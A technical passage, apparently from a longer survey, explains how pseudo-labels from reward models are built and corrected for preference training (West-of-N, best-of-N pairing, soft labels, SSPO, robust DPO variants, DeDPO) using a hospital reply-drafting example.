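| The same, plus two random outputs per post (naive self-training) | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| The same, plus best against random | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Accuracy improved only when the best summary was paired with the worst. Naive self-training labels every pair it samples, including close ones, so it adds many wrong labels. Pairing the best summary with a random one did slightly worse on accuracy but better on win rate. The two measures can diverge because the held-out human labels mostly cover summaries this policy would be unlikely to write.

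The 1.6-point gain only brought the new scalar model level with its teacher, a pairwise comparer that already scored 72.5% on the same data. That is still useful, because a scalar model takes less compute to run. Pace and colleagues found that gains were larger where the base model was more accurate, and comparable to those from a similar number of extra human labels. But the same pairing rule barely improved the much stronger reward model that Wang, Wu and colleagues started from.

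Both filters helped further, which is a little surprising because an earlier study of summarisation found that dropping uncertain human comparisons made a reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that a person's verdict on a close pair still contains information about what people want, whereas the base model's guess is less reliable. They also note that filtering shrinks the human dataset, while more pseudo-labels are easy to make.

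### What the West-of-N theorem guarantees

Pace and colleagues also prove that the labels are likely to be correct when N is large. Let $P_\theta$ be the base model's probability that one output beats another, and $P^*$ the true probability. Assume that the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, for any task and any pair. Then, as N grows without limit,

$$P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}} \mid x) \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

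The proof is three inequalities. For any other pair of outputs $y$ and $y'$ that the policy could write,

$$P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) \;\ge\; P_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(y \succ y') - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(y \succ y') - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because a large enough sample will contain the pair on which the model is most confident. Since $y$ and $y'$ can be any pair, we can choose the one with the clearest true preference. If that preference is certain, the right-hand side becomes $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

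The assumption of certainty is often a poor one. If clinicians would split 90 to 10 on even the most clearly different pair of drafts, the guarantee is only $0.9 - 2\varepsilon$, or 0.7 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The error bound is a bigger problem because it covers the worst case, while accuracy on held-out pairs is an average. Suppose the hospital's reward model is accurate on nearly all drafts but overrates warm, fluent replies that get a dose wrong. It might put such a draft ahead of a correct one with probability 0.98 when only 5% of clinicians would agree. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.93 and the theorem guarantees nothing, since its guarantee is no better than a coin toss once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.25. West-of-N also makes such errors more likely to matter, because it searches thousands of pairs for the one with the highest predicted probability. A reward model can be well calibrated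 on random pairs and still be overconfident on the pairs this search finds.

The first inequality is more useful in practice than the theorem because it holds for any N and doesn't need a certain pair. For drafts A and F, it implies that the probability that a clinician prefers A is at least $0.96 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now only has to bound the error on that pair.

In the experiments, the labels improved as N rose. GPT-4 agreed with a growing share of them up to N = 64, and Pace and colleagues saw no sign of the downturn they had thought possible at large N.

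### How many outputs to sample

Sampling more outputs widens the gap between the best and the worst, but it also means that the data contain fewer kinds of comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out both effects for reward models. Write $F(y)$ for the share of the policy's outputs that are no better than $y$. If the preferred output is the best of N and the rejected one is a separate random draw, a reward model trained on unlimited data of this kind learns the margin

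$$r(y) - r(y') = N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a bounded term}$$

When no single output is common, this is close to $(N-1)\log\big(F(y)/F(y')\big)$. For a draft at the 90th percentile and another at the 60th, the learned margin is about 0.41 with N = 2 and 2.8 with N = 8, which correspond to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.94. The ranking is right in both cases, and the wider margin is easier to learn from few examples. But the probability depends on how many drafts the developers sampled, so 0.94 is not an estimate of the share of clinicians who would agree. A reward model refitted on such pairs needs to be recalibrated against human labels.

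A larger N also reduces coverage. When N is very large, pairing the best draft with the worst repeatedly compares the same two extremes, so the reward model learns very little about the drafts in between. In a synthetic test by Pukdee and colleagues, large N was better with little data, but N = 2 was at least as good with 8,192 or more pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points of accuracy.

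Pukdee and colleagues found a milder version of this with outputs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where another reward model supplied the gold labels. Using 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as using 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger set needed four times as many labels but half as much generated text. A larger N never gave worse results in this test. They conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are easy to get, as pseudo-labels are.

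The mix of outputs in the pool also matters. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring outputs made the reward model more accurate, while adding more high-scoring ones made it considerably less accurate. The hospital group would presumably see something similar, because a reward model needs some mediocre drafts to learn the difference between a dangerous reply and an acceptable one, and a policy that writes only good drafts won't provide them.

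All of that concerns reward models, but with DPO, sampling too many outputs per prompt (too large an N) can make the trained model worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs for each prompt. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. With 400 outputs per prompt, the length-corrected win rate was 42.0%. The published figure for five outputs was 48.2%, but it came from a different team's training run.

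To find a better rule, they sampled 200 outputs per prompt and selected seven by score: the highest, the lowest, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, for each of four starting models. Preferring the output two standard deviations above the mean to the one two below usually gave the best results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing reached 48.18%, about 3 points more than preferring the highest-scoring output to the lowest. Pairs with similar scores did badly, and preferring the output two standard deviations above the mean to the one one above gave only 34.63%. No pairing left the policy worse than it had started.

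Training loss was lowest when the best draft was paired with the worst, which made Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. A likely reason is that the worst of 200 drafts is often obviously broken, so the policy learns to avoid text it would hardly ever write.

Their practical rule is to prefer the best of all N outputs and reject the worst of five chosen at random. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a score two standard deviations below the mean, although for a normal distribution it is only about 1.2 below on average. With 400 outputs, the rule scored 49.1%, 0.9 points more than the published figure for five. The uncorrected win rate rose by 2.7 points, to 50.2%. These are small gains for 80 times as much sampling. For the hospital's six drafts, the rule nearly always picks A and F anyway.

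Several other papers look at the size of the gap. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in reasoning quality did about as well as DPO on all 16,500. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the model to imitate certain completions no longer improved it, but pairing them with much worse completions made them useful again. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), however, argues that a clear gap is not enough, because DPO has no direct way to make excellent outputs more likely if the data contain none. For example, pairs of poor and terrible drafts would have large margins but teach the policy little about writing a good reply.

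### Hard and soft labels

A hard label records only which output won, while a soft label also keeps the estimated probability, such as 0.96 for A against F and 0.52 for C against D. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, which can come from the share of votes among several raters or from applying the Bradley-Terry model to a reward model's scores. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three further options for a prompted judge: asking the same question many times and averaging the answers, asking for a number, or reading the probabilities the judge gives to the two possible verdicts.

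To see the difference in training, let $h = \beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)$ be the margin implied by the policy, and let $q$ be the soft label. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(h) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-h)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(h) - q$, the same form as in self-training. At the start of training $h = 0$, so $\sigma(h) = 0.5$. With hard labels ($q = 1$) the slope is −0.5 for both pairs, and C against D pushes the policy exactly as hard as A against F. With soft labels the slopes are about −0.46 for A against F and −0.025 for C against D, so the clear pair pushes almost 19 times harder. Soft labels also give training a place to stop. The slope reaches zero when the policy's margin equals the reward model's, which is 3.3 for one pair and 0.1 for the other. A hard label has no such point and keeps widening the gap between C and D for as long as training lasts.

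The policy starts with no preference relative to its reference, so it can learn from these probabilities even though the reward model that produced them cannot.

Hard labels can cause near-ties to get larger corrections than pairs with a clear winner. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) describes a policy that gives the correct order a probability of 50% on a pair with a large reward gap and 8% on a pair with a negligible one. The slopes of the loss are −0.5 and −0.92, so the second pair gets nearly twice the correction. To fix this, the paper proposes multiplying each pair's loss by a function of its reward gap.

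Leaving out close pairs can make a policy overconfident about them. In a test on Chinese-to-English translation, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that a policy trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs preference probabilities near 0 or 1. When the training data included ties, those probabilities were closer to 0.5.

Soft labels are accurate only if the reward model's probabilities are. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small open models from Mistral, adjusts these probabilities by dividing the reward model's log-odds by a constant called a temperature. If the favoured response is actually preferred in only 85% of pairs labelled 0.96, a temperature of 1.9 lowers the log-odds from 3.3 to about 1.74 and the label to 0.85. Other loss functions correct for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

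The clinicians' hard labels record only which draft they preferred, so the size of a margin is difficult to learn from them. A clinician who thinks the rejected draft is dangerous gives the same label as one who slightly prefers the other draft's wording. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) recovers some of the lost information from indirect signs such as how quickly each person decided, since quick decisions often mean strong preferences. Some people are faster than others, so ResponseRank orders the comparisons by speed within each person's work and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger margins. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to reach the same result. The response times were simulated too, but recording real ones would take almost no extra work, and the hospital group could do so while its clinicians label the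 first 400 pairs.

### Labelling single outputs

Every rule so far needs at least two outputs for each task, but the hospital group might also have thousands of old replies on file, with only one per question. Lee and colleagues designed Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO; ICLR 2026) for such data. SSPO labels each reply good or bad by comparing its score with a threshold.

There is no separate reward model. The score is the policy's own log-probability for the reply, averaged over its $|y|$ tokens and multiplied by a constant:

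$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

SSPO finds the threshold from the labelled pairs. It collects the scores of the $n$ preferred outputs, places a small bell curve $K$ of width $h$ on each score, and averages the curves to estimate the density of winning scores:

$$\hat p_w(s) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{s - r_j}{h}\right)$$

The rejected outputs give $\hat p_l$ in the same way. With $c$ as the assumed share of good replies, the threshold $\delta$ is the value that minimises the estimated rate of mistakes:

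$$R(\delta) = c\int_{-\infty}^{\delta}\hat p_w(s)\,ds + (1-c)\int_{\delta}^{\infty}\hat p_l(s)\,ds$$

The first term counts winners that fall below the threshold and the second counts losers above it. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 0.5, which puts the threshold where the two curves cross. The scores shift as the policy trains, so SSPO re-estimates the threshold on every batch and smooths it, giving 95% of the weight to the previous value.

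A reply above the threshold contributes the loss $-\log\sigma(r - \delta)$, and one below it contributes $-\log\sigma(\delta - r)$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison with an imaginary reply that scores exactly $\delta$.

Early in training the threshold is unreliable, so SSPO begins with the labelled pairs and brings in the single replies gradually. At step $\tau$ the labelled pairs have weight

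$$\gamma = \max\!\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\; e^{-\lambda\tau}\right)$$

and the single replies have weight $1-\gamma$, where $n_L$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of labelled pairs and single replies. In the main experiment there were 611 pairs and 20,786 replies, so the weight on the pairs starts near 1 and can fall as low as 0.03.

Those 611 pairs are 1% of UltraFeedback. With them, SSPO trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with 10% of UltraFeedback. SSPO reached 30.0% with 10% and 32.4% with all of it. The result is weaker for Llama-3-8B. SSPO scored 14.8% with 1% of the pairs, and two other methods beat that with 10%, the better one reaching 16.7%.

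But the threshold labels seem to have contributed very little. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues train Mistral with ordinary DPO on the 611 pairs while also having it imitate all the single replies, without sorting them into good and bad. This scored 26.5%, while DPO on the pairs alone scored 17.0%. Adding the replies therefore raised the score by 9.5 points, and sorting them added another 0.2. With 10% of the pairs, imitation scored 29.5% and SSPO scored 30.0%. The replies came from UltraChat, a dataset meant for imitation, so most of them were probably worth copying. Sorting might matter more for old replies of uneven quality, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

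A toy test that Lee and colleagues offer as evidence of robustness is also hard to interpret. They swapped half of the labels in a simple word-preference task, and SSPO's accuracy was 75.7% with ten labelled pairs and 56.3% with 100. Swapping half of the labels leaves them with no information about which word is better, so SSPO can't have learned the answer from them.

### How far apart the scores must be

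SSPO's theorem promises a threshold that separates all the winning scores from all the losing ones in the labelled data, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Write $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ for the two mean scores, and place the threshold $t_1$ above the losers' mean and $t_2$ below the winners'. If both sets of scores have unit variance and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the condition is

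$$n_L\left(e^{-t_1^2/2} + e^{-t_2^2/2}\right) \le \alpha, \qquad \mu_w - \mu_l = t_1 + t_2$$

For 600 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and $t_1 = t_2 = t$, the condition becomes $1200\,e^{-t^2/2} \le 0.05$, so $t$ must be at least $\sqrt{2\ln 24000} \approx 4.49$. The two means must therefore be at least about nine standard deviations apart.

No reward model discussed so far comes close to this. If the winning and losing scores are independent and normally distributed, a model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly has mean scores only about 0.95 standard deviations apart, and even the best threshold would mislabel 32% of single outputs. Judging a reply on its own is therefore harder than choosing between two, and it is harder still with Bradley-Terry scores because they aren't comparable across questions. Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation for a model that has already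 learned to separate good from bad, and their plots show heavy overlap early in training. The theorem doesn't apply in the conditions the hospital group would be working under.

### What published recipes do

Recent open models commonly pair the highest-scoring output for a prompt with the lowest, usually from a modest number of outputs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes sampling four outputs per prompt, scoring them with a prompted judge, gpt-oss-120b, and pairing the highest with the lowest. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the same rule with 12 outputs for its 8-billion-parameter model and eight for its 70-billion-parameter model, which takes more compute to generate text. Its developers took the prompts from an existing preference dataset and discarded the responses and labels. The smaller model trains entirely on pairs that it generates and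 a judge labels during training, while the larger one first trains on a fixed set.

*Ministral 3* is the clearest example of soft labels. The policy generates two outputs for each prompt, a pairwise reward model estimates the probability that each is better, and the loss includes both possible preference orders, weighted by those probabilities. An output that repeats itself endlessly loses automatically, regardless of the reward model's estimate. For the reasoning models, the developers remove the private reasoning before scoring, so the reward model evaluates only the reply. They report that labelling fresh outputs during training worked significantly better than using a fixed set of pairs.

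The first *Apertus* (2025) release did not use preference pairs for most topics. Instead, a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the completions, and the QRPO training method used those scores directly. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and AI systems had curated together, so its success is weak evidence of how well a model fitted to 400 pairs would work.

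Some developers still use people where they don't trust a score. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 preference pairs for a small language model. An in-house reward model scored the outputs for open-ended writing, but people built and labelled the pairs that test whether the model follows precise instructions. For safety, the developers preferred refusals written by the model itself. Human-written refusals were so unlike its usual style that training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills.

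The recipes also include small rules that aren't in the theory. For safety prompts, the LLM-jp-4 developers require the best output to score above 3 and to beat the worst by at least 1, to avoid pairing two bad answers. They also drop pairs in which one output is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy doesn't just learn to write longer replies.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that 11.52% of its sets of five outputs contained two identical scores. The cause was bfloat16, a compact number format that many developers use to save memory. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so scores of 17.52 and 17.55 both round to 17.5. The paper drops the sets with ties. LLM-jp-4 instead breaks ties at random and can keep up to two of the lowest-scoring outputs as rejected ones. A group that pairs neighbouring drafts such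 as C and D should check for ties first, because rounding could decide many of its labels.

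## What can a model learn from labels that another model made?

The hospital group's 20,000 pseudo-labels contain only what a pretrained language model learned from the clinicians' first 400 verdicts. It is not obvious why the policy should learn anything from them that it could not learn from the verdicts themselves.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state the puzzle precisely in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data, which includes fitting a reward model to it, can lose information about the data's source but never add any. They also prove that optimising a policy against the reward model gives the same result as running DPO on the original pairs, provided that the policy and the reward model can represent the same scoring functions and training finds the exact optimum for both.

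In their experiments, however, the extra step helped. They ran DPO on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using Pythia language models, and fitted a reward model to the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per post, scored them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With the same number of training steps, this second policy did better than the first, with GPT-4o as the judge. Even a policy already trained on the human labels improved after further training on the reward model's pairs. The posts all came from the labelled set, so the gain did not depend on new tasks.

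### Where the gain comes from

Swamy and colleagues think the best explanation is that judging a reply is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model only has to give a finished reply one number, while a policy has to choose every word. Suppose the clinicians prefer replies that tell patients when to seek urgent help. A reward model might learn to recognise this advice from 400 comparisons, even if DPO on the same pairs did not make the policy give it reliably. The reward model can then rank sampled replies, so that the policy learns from those that include the advice.

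Two of their results support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task. Separate reward models were also more accurate on held-out pairs than scores computed from a policy's own word probabilities, as in DPO.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which trains a verifier to choose among a policy's proposed actions, cites two theoretical results on how error falls with more data. When experts solve a task in different ways, the shortfall of a policy that imitates them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples, while a verifier's error shrinks at roughly $1/n$. A hundred times more data would therefore cut the policy's shortfall by a factor of at most 10 and the verifier's error by a factor of about 100. These results assume demonstrations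 with known rewards, so they are only suggestive for preference pairs.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes part of this argument. It tests models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Models that score outputs the way DPO does learned to recognise valid cycles without being able to produce them, so having to learn to produce good outputs can't be why their scores are less accurate. But the experiment doesn't refute the broader idea that judging is easier than producing, since a model that can recognise a cycle but not write one is an extreme case of it.

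Selection is another source of the gain, and it may explain why only best-against-worst pairs made Pace and colleagues' reward model more accurate. Suppose scores $s$ and true quality $g$ both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation $\rho$. The output with the highest score then has expected quality

$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{best}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{best}}]$$

so a scorer with a correlation of 0.5 achieves half the gain of a perfect one. In a simulation with 4,096 outputs, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measured 50.2%. The effect on labels is larger. Under the same assumptions, this scorer orders a random pair correctly only 67% of the time, but it is right about 79% of the time on the best and worst of four outputs and about 97% on the best and worst of 64. A mediocre scorer can therefore produce quite a reliable dataset, provided that its errors are independent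 random noise. If it favours long replies, the best and worst of 64 may be little more than the longest and the shortest.

The third explanation is coverage. DPO's loss applies only to the outputs in its pairs, so the policy can drift towards replies that nobody has compared. Labelling new samples from the policy adds the replies it produces now to the training data. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because those labels come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs. They also found that the win rate barely changed when they nearly tripled the training set by adding posts from outside the labelled set.

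But another of their results fits the coverage explanation better. They built a dataset in which every summary came from the starting policy and GPT-4o supplied the gold labels. Running DPO on new samples from that policy, labelled by the reward model, did no better than running it on the original pairs, but new samples from the improved policy did help. If easier judging were the full explanation, both sets of new samples should have helped.

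All three probably contribute. The failed attempt to add more posts should make the hospital group cautious, since it suggests that new outputs matter more than new tasks. However, the summarisation dataset contains tens of thousands of comparisons on one narrow task, while 400 verdicts leave many kinds of medical question uncovered. In either case, the benefit depends on what kind of mistakes the reward model makes.

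### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose that 90% of clinicians would prefer draft A to draft B, and that something then flips 20% of the labels at random. Write $p$ for the true preference rate and $\varepsilon$ for the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, give the rate at which A wins in the resulting data:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

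Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* that the margin DPO learns is the log-odds of the observed rate $q$, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The true rate $p = 0.9$ would give a margin of $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, but the flips lower the observed rate to $0.74$ and the margin to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The policy still prefers A, but less strongly. Any flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half preserves the direction of the preference, because $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$ keeps $q$ on the same side of one half as $p$.

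Random errors mainly mean that developers need more labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), the bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which labels are flipped, $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of pairs. Keeping the bound constant therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. By this measure, 20,000 pseudo-labels with 20% random errors are equivalent to about 7,200 clean ones, which is still far more than 400.

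### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can also restore the size of the margin. Let $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$ be the DPO loss when the policy's margin is $h$. Reversing the label changes it to $\ell(-h)$. The aim is to find weights $a$ and $b$ for which the combined loss $a\,\ell(h) + b\,\ell(-h)$, computed from noisy labels, equals the clean loss on average. The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the weights must satisfy

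$$(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b = 0$$

Solving these gives the robust DPO loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a 20% flip rate, the loss gives the observed label a weight of $4/3$ and the reversed label a weight of $-1/3$. It is minimized at a preference rate of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon) = (0.74-0.2)/0.6 = 0.9$, which is the true value.

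Conservative DPO, an older method, instead adds the reversed label, giving the original label a weight of 0.8 and the reversed one 0.2. This makes the policy less confident but moves it further from the true preferences. In the same example, the target falls from 0.74 to 0.64 and the margin from 1.05 to 0.59.

The robust DPO loss has no minimum when a pair has only one label, as is the case in most real datasets. As $h$ grows, the negative term keeps lowering the loss, so a flexible policy can widen the margin indefinitely.

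Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the noisy label with the policy's prediction of that noisy label. Apart from a constant, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(h) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-h)\big]$$

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss and rejected it as biased, because its average differs from the clean loss. Its minimum is still at the right value, since the prediction matches 0.74 exactly when $\sigma(h) = 0.9$. The loss also flattens when the policy strongly disagrees with a label, so that label has little influence.

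Wang, Liu and colleagues tested these losses on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the gold labels come from people, and flipped extra labels at random. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the trained Llama-3.2-3B to the same model before preference training.

| Loss | No extra flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
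| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

The flip rate is rarely known, so they tuned it for each method. They also argue that overestimating it does no harm with UDPO. Their proof assumes that every pair has a certain winner, which isn't true of most human preferences. If clinicians split 90 to 10 on a pair, no labels flip, and the developers assume a flip rate of 20%, the loss pushes the margin towards infinity and the policy treats a strong preference as a certainty.

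### Errors that all point the same way

A reward model flips labels systematically. Suppose it favours long drafts, and consider pairs in which 90% of clinicians would choose the shorter one. The reward model picks the longer draft 60% of the time when a clinician would choose the shorter one, and every time when a clinician would choose the longer one. Qu and colleagues also cover this case, in which the flip rate depends on the clinician's verdict. The shorter draft wins in only $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ of the labels, so the learned margin is $\log(0.36/0.64) = -0.58$ instead of 2.20. Because the sign has reversed, DPO teaches the policy to prefer the worse draft.

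More pseudo-labels of this kind won't correct the error. Going from 200 to 20,000 narrows the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate from about 0.29–0.43 to 0.353–0.367, so the policy becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Relabelling the same pairs doesn't help either, because a fixed reward model gives a pair the same scores every time.

This problem can occur even when the overall error rate is low. If a third of all pairs are like this and the reward model labels the rest correctly, only 18% of its labels are wrong. That is fewer than in the random example, where the policy still learned every preference in the right direction.

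Robust DPO increases the error here because it assumes that every pair has the same chance of a flipped label. With $\varepsilon = 0.18$, it changes the target for these pairs from 0.36 to $(0.36-0.18)/0.64 = 0.28$, further from the clinicians' 0.9. The correction always moves a preference away from one half, which is the wrong direction if most of the labels are wrong.

Some newer methods let the flip rate depend on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, proposes a version of DPO that does this. Wang, Liu and colleagues extend their theory to such rates, but require each to be below one half. A more basic difficulty is that the data would also show a rate of 0.36 if only 36% of clinicians preferred the shorter draft and the reward model made no mistakes. The pseudo-labels alone can't distinguish these cases.

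### Spotting bad labels during training

Another approach is to look for suspicious labels as the policy trains. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each label as possibly correct, flipped or tied. As evidence, they take the policy's own margin, subtract a running average and divide by a running standard deviation. A result well above zero suggests that the label is correct, one well below zero suggests that it is flipped, and one near zero suggests that the two outputs are about equally good. The method converts this result into three weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO, and the corrections are introduced gradually, mainly for pairs where one weight dominates.

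Cho and colleagues compared each method with DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. With 30% of the training labels flipped, PLC-DPO still won 61.9% of comparisons against DPO trained without the added flips, and its closest rival won 56.9%. This test had only 80 questions.

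Without the ability to reverse labels, PLC-DPO's average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. Removing the gradual start and the confidence check lowered it to 48.9%, so correcting labels too early can be worse than leaving them alone. PLC-DPO also seems to overestimate how many labels are wrong. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, it gave the "flipped" option an average weight of about 27%. Some of the original labels, which came from a language model's ratings, were presumably wrong as well, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

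The bigger problem for the hospital group is that PLC-DPO judges labels by the policy's own margins. If the policy has learned from the reward model to favour long replies, its margins will match the length-biased labels, and PLC-DPO will treat those labels as correct. It may even reverse labels where the clinicians themselves preferred the short reply. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can mislead when the policy and its reference share systematic errors.

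Qu and colleagues use consistency as evidence instead. Their method, PACMR-DPO, trains a small network to weight each pair, aiming for a policy whose preference stays the same when the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back. This needs no clean labels, and it may catch preferences that depend on how the prompt happens to be worded. But the translation leaves the two replies and their lengths unchanged, so a preference for length would pass the test easily.

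*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* proves that no earlier alignment loss leaves the trained model unchanged under severe label noise. It proposes a loss that does, Hölder-DPO, which also estimates how likely each label is to be clean. Hölder-DPO too uses only the noisy labels, so it has no independent record of what the clinicians want.

### Measuring the bias with human labels

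The clinicians' verdicts provide that record. Wherever a pair has both a clinician's label and a pseudo-label, developers can see how the two differ, and they can use the difference to correct the rest of the data. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* builds this idea into a loss called DeDPO. Write $z$ for a human label, $\hat z$ for a pseudo-label, $n_L$ for the number of human-labelled pairs and $n_U$ for the number without human labels. With $\ell(z)$ now standing for the DPO loss when the label is $z$, the DeDPO loss is

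$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n_L+n_U}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\hat z) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

The first term is the loss on pseudo-labels for every pair, including pairs that people have judged. The second term estimates how much that loss would change if human labels replaced the pseudo-labels. On average, the pseudo-label parts of the two terms cancel, leaving the loss on human labels. For the pairs where clinicians prefer the shorter draft, the pseudo-labels give a rate of 0.36. The human-labelled pairs show that this is 0.54 too low, so the corrected target is 0.9.

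The correction comes from *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023), which applied it to ordinary self-training. Standard self-training divides the correction by the total number of examples, which makes it too small. Dividing by the number of labelled examples instead makes the true parameters a local minimum of the loss.

DeDPO depends on two assumptions. The first is that people label a random sample of the pairs, or that the developers know how likely each pair was to receive a human label and weight it accordingly. If the clinicians chose their 400 comparisons from easy questions, the correction would measure the bias only on easy questions. The second is that the labelling model is independent of the human labels used for the correction. If the developers fit a reward model to the same 400 verdicts, which the paper calls double-dipping, the model will agree with nearly all of them, and the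 estimated bias will be close to zero however badly it does on the other 20,000 questions.

The image generators in these experiments were trained on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. In the mixed sets, people labelled 1,250 pairs and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL labelled the other 3,750. Its labels agreed with people's about 83% of the time. The scores below come from PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences, and higher is better.

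| Labels used for DPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same, with DeDPO's correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding Qwen's labels without correction made almost no difference, while the corrected version did about as well as training on four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, Qwen agreed with people about 93% of the time, so there was less to correct, and most of the gains were within the variation between runs.

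Human raters saw smaller differences. In a blind test that excluded ties, they preferred DeDPO's images over those from simple mixing 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. They also preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels over DeDPO 54.0% of the time, so PickScore probably overstates how much of the gap the correction closes.

Simple mixing scored best at 8,800 pairs and did worse as the pool of synthetic labels grew. DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 pairs and declined less than simple mixing at 98,800. Bias in the labels is only part of the reason, because the added pairs were of lower quality and even training on human labels gave worse results.

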